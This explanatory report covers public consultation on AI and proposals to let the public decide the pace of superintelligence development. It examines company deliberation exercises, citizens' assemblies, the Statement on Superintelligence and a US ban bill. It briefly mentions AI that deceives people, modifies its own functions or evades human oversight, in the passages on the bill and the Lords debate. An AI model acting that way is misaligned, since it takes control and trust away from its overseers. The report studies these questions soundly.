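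A separate survey did cover the pace of AI development. At the end of 2025, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who don't use AI, to choose the three measures most likely to ensure that AI serves humanity. Of those surveyed, 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

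### What governments and universities asked

While governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the People's Panel on AI followed the summit from outside for four days. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* describes how its 11 members, chosen at random, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit by livestream. The campaign group that organised the panel had support from the Mozilla Foundation and others, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*. The panel had the unusually open task of saying what it had learned and recommending what should happen next. Its first recommendation, recorded by Davies (2023) in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, was a global governing body for AI in which citizens would take part. Such a body might well have power over the pace of AI development. However, 11 people are too few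 to represent England, let alone the world, and nobody at the summit was obliged to respond to them.

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a larger panel during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* summarises the panel's conclusions as a call for responsible, ambitious and beneficial AI. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* says members wrote a vision of what is and is not desirable in AI's development instead of a list of recommendations. One of their nine messages was that AI should help workers and not replace them, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024).

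The panel presented its messages on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Press Club Brussels Europe noted "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the law, especially on deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. If the panel had met a year earlier, it could have pointed out these gaps while legislators were still negotiating the text.

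The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them with a survey of 734 residents. The proposals concern how to regulate and support the deployment of AI (EPFL AI Center, *AI, good servant, bad master*). This was a sensible emphasis for a small country, because Swiss voters can control how their schools and hospitals use AI but have little influence on how fast American companies train new models.

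Americans have more power over the pace of advanced AI development than anyone else, but the national deliberation that Stanford held in October 2025 dealt instead with a Colorado law. The law concerns software that makes predictions about people and helps decide, for instance, who gets a job or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the law covers these systems "rather than generative AI", so the models that frontier developers compete to build were outside its scope.

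### How much power the companies have given up

A company can consult thousands of people and still decide everything itself. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, have devised a scale called the Democracy Levels to measure how much of a decision has moved from a company or government to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels that engineers use to rate self-driving cars:

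| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, when the company wants it and on a question the company chooses |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a certain condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model |
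| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

Anthropic's public constitution reaches Level 1 because it clearly informed the company's work. Anthropic trained a research model on it and later used one of its clauses in training a model for release. To reach Level 2, Anthropic would have needed rules, fixed beforehand, for turning the public's statements into principles and for accepting or rejecting them. It had rules for moderating statements, but its researchers used their own judgement to merge and reword them, and the company had not promised to adopt the result. With a binding promise, the same process could have reached Level 3.

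Meta's 2023 forum is also at Level 1, because Meta chose the subject and the date, and its staff interpreted the results. Meta could have reached Level 3 by promising, for example, that its chatbots would identify themselves as bots if a majority in every country wanted this. It could have reached Level 4 by promising to hold a binding forum before launching any new kind of chatbot.

Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately from level, and two exercises at the same level can differ considerably in quality. Meta's participants were better informed because they heard from experts and one another, while Anthropic's produced something the company could use more directly. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company must restore or remove particular posts, reaches Level 4 because its rulings are binding, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues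 also warn against giving binding power to a process that leaves its participants uninformed.

A grade applies only to the decisions that a process covers. Anthropic and Meta are both still at Level 0 on the pace of development, and would be even if the public had complete control over how their chatbots talk to users. Ovadya and colleagues think a company has most reason to share a decision when it affects outsiders who cannot opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. One of their examples is the safety standard a model must meet before release. By these criteria, the case for consulting the public is stronger for superintelligence, which nobody can opt out of, than for a flirtatious chatbot, which people can stop using. Companies have mostly consulted people where the case is weaker.

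### Whether advice without control is worth having

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, argues that these exercises let companies look democratic without giving anything up. It describes OpenAI's grants as "market research masquerading as a public good" because they had no connection to the company's release decisions. It also thinks Anthropic's participants knew too little about language models, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient".

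The charge is plausible, because a company that has asked the public about small matters can easily seem to have asked about large ones too. People also tend to enjoy being consulted. Meta's participants in every country gave the forum at least eight out of ten, and research that Wielinga and Buijsman describe found that people accept a decision more readily once they have had a chance to speak. OpenAI's grants totalled $1 million, which is very little to spend for that much goodwill. OpenAI warned applicants about "participation washing" and said the programme was meant to complement government regulation, not replace it.

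If companies hoped to gain legitimacy through these consultations, they have had little success. More than two years after the first one, Anthropic found that 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and most people have probably never heard of the consultations. The greater danger is that legislators might take a record of public consultation as a reason not to regulate the companies.

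Landemore defends the pilots as proof that large-scale consultation works and that public input can improve a model. She is largely right that it is feasible. Meta's forum showed that 1,545 people can deliberate in four languages over one weekend. Anthropic's interviews showed that a company can question 80,000 people in a week, though nobody has yet got that many people to deliberate with one another about AI.

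The evidence that public input improves models is more limited, since it comes from one small reduction in bias in one small model. But the reduction was especially large for disability, and the public's constitution had put more weight on accessibility, so the model seems to have changed in roughly the way people asked. That is a good reason to let the public help write a chatbot's rules, but weaker evidence that people would judge wisely whether to build superintelligence, because no one can try both choices and compare the results.

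Landemore also gives the critics one of their best arguments. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. The public had no part in it, although Anthropic had shown in 2023 that it knew how to involve them. Landemore writes that the proof of concept exists but "the will to use it" is missing.

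Ovadya and colleagues advise patience, because organisations need practice and can fail badly if they take on too much at once. That was a fair defence of a first experiment in 2023, but it is less convincing for Meta, which has held forums since 2022 and made none of their results binding.

### Using AI to consult people

AI already helps run many consultations. It moderates the small groups in Meta's forums, and it conducted and analysed Anthropic's interviews. A system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement on behalf of a group and revises it after members criticise it. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

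The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, regular surveys of people around the world that use AI. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that have used them. One finding was that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. That suggests many people might be willing to hand over authority in the way Lazar and Pascal fear, though someone can think AI would decide better and still not want it to decide.

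Researchers at Google DeepMind have gone further and tested AI agents that deliberate in people's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods, and rated their satisfaction with each out of ten:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
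| Taking part in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Being interviewed by an agent, which then joined the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People liked speaking for themselves, but they preferred sending an agent over leaving everything to one system. They considered speaking for themselves and sending an agent about equally fair. Taking part changed people's preferences slightly more than sending an agent did, which matters because changing one's mind is much of the point of deliberating. However, no participant talked to another person. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather send an agent or join a discussion with other people, opinion split evenly.

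The same researchers ran almost 6,000 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. An agent pulled the final budget further towards its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those based on a model from the French company Mistral had the least. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct their agents or could afford a better model could therefore get more than their share. Four in five of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

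Simulated people also seem to be too agreeable. In an earlier round of 1,000 discussions, they had to write rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that act together. They agreed at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to create some conflict. Real people would be unlikely to agree so quickly on whether to slow AI down. The models' values may also be a problem. Landemore cites The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. It found that the models often held more extreme views than the average person, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth.

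Many people would rather keep AI out of public deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public discussion, such as checking facts or summarising arguments, with each task randomly assigned to a person or an AI. Respondents were less interested in joining when an AI did the work, and they expected a worse discussion. They were reacting to short descriptions, so some might change their minds after taking part in a discussion that uses AI.

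People who saw greater risks in AI were more reluctant to take part in consultations run by AI. If AI ran a consultation about the pace of AI, the people most worried about it would be the most likely to stay away. Some of OpenAI's grant teams had already found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Together, these effects could make a large online consultation run by AI overstate public enthusiasm for AI.

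## Proposals for a public decision on the pace

Several proposals since October 2025 would let the public decide how fast to build more capable models, or at least give people more influence than the consultations did. They differ in who would decide, on what, and why anyone would have to obey:

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could decide | What would make it stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Scientists and the public | When to lift a prohibition on superintelligence | Left open |
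| Moratorium debated in the House of Lords (January 2026) | Governments | Whether to halt superintelligence worldwide | A treaty |
| Hélène Landemore's three-tier plan (August 2026) | Chatbot users, then citizens' assemblies | What AI is for and what it must never do | Reputation |
| Landemore and Audrey Tang's assembly (September 2026) | Citizens from around the world | The pace of frontier AI | Trust between rivals |
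| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Congress and a new federal department | A ban on superintelligence and rules for other advanced AI | Prison and the closure of companies |

### The Statement on Superintelligence

According to the Future of Life Institute, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, so the demand appeals to people who otherwise agree on little.

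The two conditions seem to leave scientists to judge whether developers can control superintelligence, and the public to judge whether it wants the technology. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* makes the same division, with experts explaining what is possible and public deliberation settling what is desirable.

But scientists cannot settle by themselves what "safely" means, because that depends on how much risk people will accept. The public would therefore have to set a limit before scientists could say whether developers had met it. Somebody would also have to declare that a consensus existed. One candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

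The Statement would require public support for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. This is defensible because a government can reverse a ban but not an extinction. However, if the ban delayed a cure, people who died waiting for it would have had no say in the delay.

### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The signatories did not define buy-in, and the vagueness probably helped to attract them. A definition would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose scientists have reached their consensus and pollsters ask everyone whether to lift the prohibition. In this example the populations are roughly real but the opinions are imaginary:

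| Region | Share of world population | Want to lift the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Oceania | 59% | 62% |
| Africa | 19% | 58% |
| The Americas | 13% | 42% |
| Europe | 9% | 36% |

Worldwide support for lifting it is

(0.59 × 62) + (0.19 × 58) + (0.13 × 42) + (0.09 × 36) ≈ 56%

The same opinions pass some tests of buy-in and fail others:

| Test | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half in a worldwide poll | 56% | Yes |
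| Two-thirds in a worldwide poll | 56% | No |
| More than half in a worldwide referendum | 48% | No |
| More than half of national parliaments | About 60% | Yes |
| More than half in every region | Two regions out of four | No |

The referendum fails because the example assumes that 70% of opponents vote but only 50% of supporters do. That is plausible, since someone who fears for her children's lives has a strong reason to vote. The "yes" votes then come from 0.56 × 0.5, or 28%, of adults, and the "no" votes from 0.44 × 0.7, or 31%. The parliamentary test assumes that each parliament follows the majority in its region. About 115 of the UN's 193 members are in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and Tuvalu's parliament counts as much as India's.

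A poll is the cheapest test and the easiest to manipulate. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls, in which 55% to 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The imaginary poll passed by only six points, so whoever wrote the question could easily have changed the result. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, considers polls useful only as "broad indicators" of which rules people would accept.

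A referendum gives people time to hear a campaign, and its result carries more authority. But the United States has no procedure for a national one, and companies can spend heavily on campaigns. In 2020, 59% of California voters approved a ballot measure that let Uber, Lyft and similar companies keep treating drivers as contractors. The companies had spent about $200 million on the measure, and AI developers could afford far more.

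Parliaments can turn a decision into law, though their members may ignore what voters think. China's legislature almost always approves what the Communist Party's leaders propose, so its vote would be weak evidence of public opinion in China.

Requiring a majority in every region would protect people in Europe and the Americas from a risk that others had voted to impose on them. It would also let just over half of Europeans, less than 5% of humanity, keep the prohibition in place for everyone. Such a veto seems reasonable if superintelligence might still kill people, but much less so if scientists really have shown it to be safe and Africans are waiting for new medicines.

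Opinion can also change after the vote. Sweden amends its constitution only if parliament approves the same text twice, with a general election in between. An irreversible decision about superintelligence deserves no less care, and a similar rule would at least show that support had lasted longer than one campaign.

### Landemore's three tiers

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might become "radically more powerful" within a decade and transform the economy faster than the industrial revolution did. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the institutions needed to steer it. Landemore agrees with every word but objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She has the same complaint about two widely read forecasts,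 *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031*, which treat the public as people to protect or to rally behind a plan.

Her complaint has merit, because the signatories wanted policymakers to understand the economics of AI but did not ask them to find out what their voters wanted from it. Her reading of "policymakers" is a little unfair, though, since voters choose many of them.

Landemore's alternative would work at three speeds:

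1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, preferably convened by the UN, then approves, amends or replaces the text.

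If AI advances too quickly for the slower stages, the first draft will still be available. Landemore would rather begin with people meeting in person. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, Fortune, 2023) already argued for assemblies chosen by lot. She now turns to the AI companies because no government can question so many people in one week. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million.

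A large number of answers does not make a sample representative. Suppose a quarter of the world's adults use these chatbots, and 40% of the users want AI to slow down, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true figure for all adults is then

(0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 60) = 55%

A survey of users would still report 40% even if every user replied. Unless Chinese companies ran the same survey, it would also miss nearly everyone in mainland China, where none of the three chatbots is officially available. The companies asking the questions would have a large financial interest in the answers.

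Landemore accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without consulting women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. American women waited more than 130 years for that correction. Her reply works for a statement of principles, which later stages can rewrite, but it would fail if a company treated the first draft as permission to build superintelligence, because that step would be irreversible. An unrepresentative survey might justify delaying that step while better consultations take place.

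AI summaries of a billion answers might also lose whatever was unusual about them. Landemore cites evidence that language models compress the world's moral diversity. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, a commentary on her plan, adds that language models can't stand in for humanity because their training data is limited. Landemore suggests publishing results by region, since many Westerners prioritize privacy and caution, while many Africans and Indians prioritize development and control over their own data. She also wants several models to debate the draft, with a record of the positions they took and dropped, though she admits that a few companies would control all the models.

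Human discussion in the second stage is a better safeguard, because people can object if the summary leaves out their views. Independent researchers could also check the first draft against a random sample of the original answers. They should look especially for answers from people who want AI development to stop, since a summary meant to find common ground is likely to omit them.

None of Landemore's three opening questions is about pace. A constitution could list things that AI must never do and still let companies train stronger models as fast as they liked. The organisers could fix this by asking people whether developers should slow down and what they themselves would give up for a slowdown.

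She does not expect the constitution to bind governments in court. Her model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. But the UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties that turned it into legal duties did not take effect until 1976. An AI constitution that took that long to gain force would probably come too late.

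Landemore therefore adds quicker penalties. Governments that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. This might worry a country like Portugal, but the United States, which has the most power over the pace, would have the least to fear because American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

### An assembly that rivals could trust

In September, Landemore returned with Audrey Tang to the problem of binding governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt because they think each rival would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. If that is right, the rivals don't need a world government to force them, only inspectors to check what each side is doing and a witness every side believes. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national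 governments.

Choosing members by lot gives them some of that independence. A farmer from Bolivia who owns no AI shares and will never run for office has little reason to favour OpenAI or the Chinese state. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines a similar design, with an independent core assembly and other assemblies that communities organise themselves.

One precedent is the global citizens' assembly formed before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Organisers used population data to draw 100 places around the world by lottery, local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a new global assembly was being set up, initially on climate, and argued for using such a body to counter the AI race between nations.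 A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is now calling for global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. American officials might well refuse to trust an assembly with so few Americans, especially if they suspected that the Chinese members could not safely vote against their government. Secret ballots would help protect those members. Giving China and the United States equal numbers of seats would help with the imbalance between them, but the assembly would then represent humanity less well.

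Ordinary citizens also cannot tell whether a data centre is secretly training a new model. They would have to rely on inspectors, as a jury relies on expert witnesses. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no citizens' assembly, but governments generally accept its findings because its inspectors can enter nuclear sites and take measurements. An AI inspectorate with similar access might also reassure rivals without an assembly.

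The assembly would be more useful for choosing the limits that inspectors enforce. It could decide how much risk is acceptable or what evidence of safety a developer must provide before training a stronger model. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could also set bounds in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

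Governments could still ignore an assembly's advice. Landemore cites the Irish and French assemblies as proof that the method works, but their results differed because of what politicians did next. Ireland's government put its assembly's advice on abortion to a referendum in 2018, and voters changed the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot. The region's parliament must explain itself when it rejects a recommendation from a citizens' assembly, a modest duty but more than any company has accepted so far.

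A frontier developer could also promise, without waiting for a treaty, not to start a larger training run until an independent assembly had approved it. This would reach Level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. The first company to make this promise would risk falling behind, so the promise might have to take effect only once its main competitors had made it too.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

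Congress could bind every American developer at once. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has issued safety rules
- require developers to submit plans before they build advanced systems and get approval before they release them
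- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, or a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

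The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI and perhaps some current models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), makes this objection in its title.

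This is a serious flaw in a bill that depends on public support. Most Americans oppose building superintelligence, but about half use chatbots and would presumably object to losing them. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and legislators could narrow the definition. According to Reason, he has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

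When he announced the bill, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But the bill gives the decisions to Congress, a federal department and a board of experts. Americans could influence those decisions through elections, while people elsewhere could do so only through treaties their governments signed.

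The permanent ban has no condition for lifting it, although a later Congress could repeal it. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez included an explicit condition in their proposed moratorium on new AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause requiring that law to "expressly" end the moratorium. This is a clear test of buy-in that courts could enforce, but a narrow majority in Congress could meet it, which is a low bar for a risk to the whole world.

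A cabinet department would also answer to the president, who would nominate its head. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and could choose someone who would approve every application. He would have less to gain from leaving the department unstaffed, because the pause would continue until it issued rules. The bill thus gives developers, who can now operate without a regulator, a reason to want a working one.

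Some critics who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar has argued that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months, and a new department could easily take longer to write its first rules.

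Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), even if the bill failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policies. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, December 2026).

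### The House of Lords debate

British legislators had discussed an international moratorium months earlier. On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose one. The debate, published in Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, was the second in a month on the dangers of advanced AI. In the first, according to Hansard, Lord Fairfax of Cameron cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

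Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones preferred the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but ratification by every UN member took until 2009. Governments also had an easier task than they would with superintelligence, because manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals and no substitute for superintelligence exists.

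Several peers who feared superintelligence still doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought it unenforceable. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on compulsory safety testing.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West adopted a "one-sided moratorium". But Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, which would bind other countries too. Building frontier AI also still takes thousands of scarce chips, which puts it well beyond al-Qaeda's reach, though better algorithms could reduce the number needed.

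The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not commit to seeking a moratorium. She defended Britain's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, and said the country's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Clement-Jones had already objected that this policy cannot work for superintelligence, because nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator.

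In the House of Lords debate, peers spent most of their time on whether governments would obey a moratorium and hardly any on whether the public should have a say in one. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee mentioned the Statement on Superintelligence, but she described its condition as "public consensus", a much stricter test than the buy-in it calls for. The House of Lords is unelected, and the debate ended without a vote.

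Hunt's most useful example was the Warnock committee. In 1984 this British inquiry, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, recommended that scientists not keep human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, no scientist could keep one alive that long. Parliament debated the question for years, made the limit law in 1990 and created an agency to license the research. Legislators settled a moral question before the technology made it urgent, and the limit lasted. The United States could follow the same steps to limit AI, but Britain could act alone at much less risk because embryo research never offered a rival country a military advantage.

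### Lobbying and lack of time

Any effective proposal would cost AI companies a great deal of money, so they would have good reason to resist it. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre complains that they already fight "tooth-and-nail" against substantial regulation. He wrote that before company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, but supporting a slower pace in principle is easier than accepting a particular law.

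Legislators are the most exposed to this pressure, because they need money for their next campaign and companies know who they are. Members of a citizens' assembly are harder to lobby, because nobody knows their names until the lottery and they return to private life when the assembly ends. Companies could still try to influence who briefs the members, or wait until the assembly has finished and lobby the government that receives its advice.

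AI companies might also pay for the assembly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that they already fund research inspired by random selection and deliberation, and argues for a broader research agenda. Landemore asks technology leaders to commit real resources to her plan. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest in company funding by taxing developers and letting an independent body spend the money. No company could then withdraw its support after an unwelcome recommendation.

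Finding enough time for a global assembly would be harder than finding the money. Ireland's assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum took place 18 months later, even though Ireland is a small country where people had argued about the subject for decades. In September 2026 Dario Amodei feared that dangerous swarms of AI agents might be only six to twelve months away, and a global assembly could hardly finish before then.

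The order of events therefore matters as much as the method. Under Landemore's plan, companies would keep building while the public deliberated. The Statement and the American bill call for development to stop first, which would give people time to think but put more pressure on a government that feared a rival. As a compromise, Congress could pause larger training runs for a few months, no longer than the American lead, while an assembly advised on what should follow. Officials could use that time to seek an agreement with China, since without one the pause would probably have to end before the assembly had finished.
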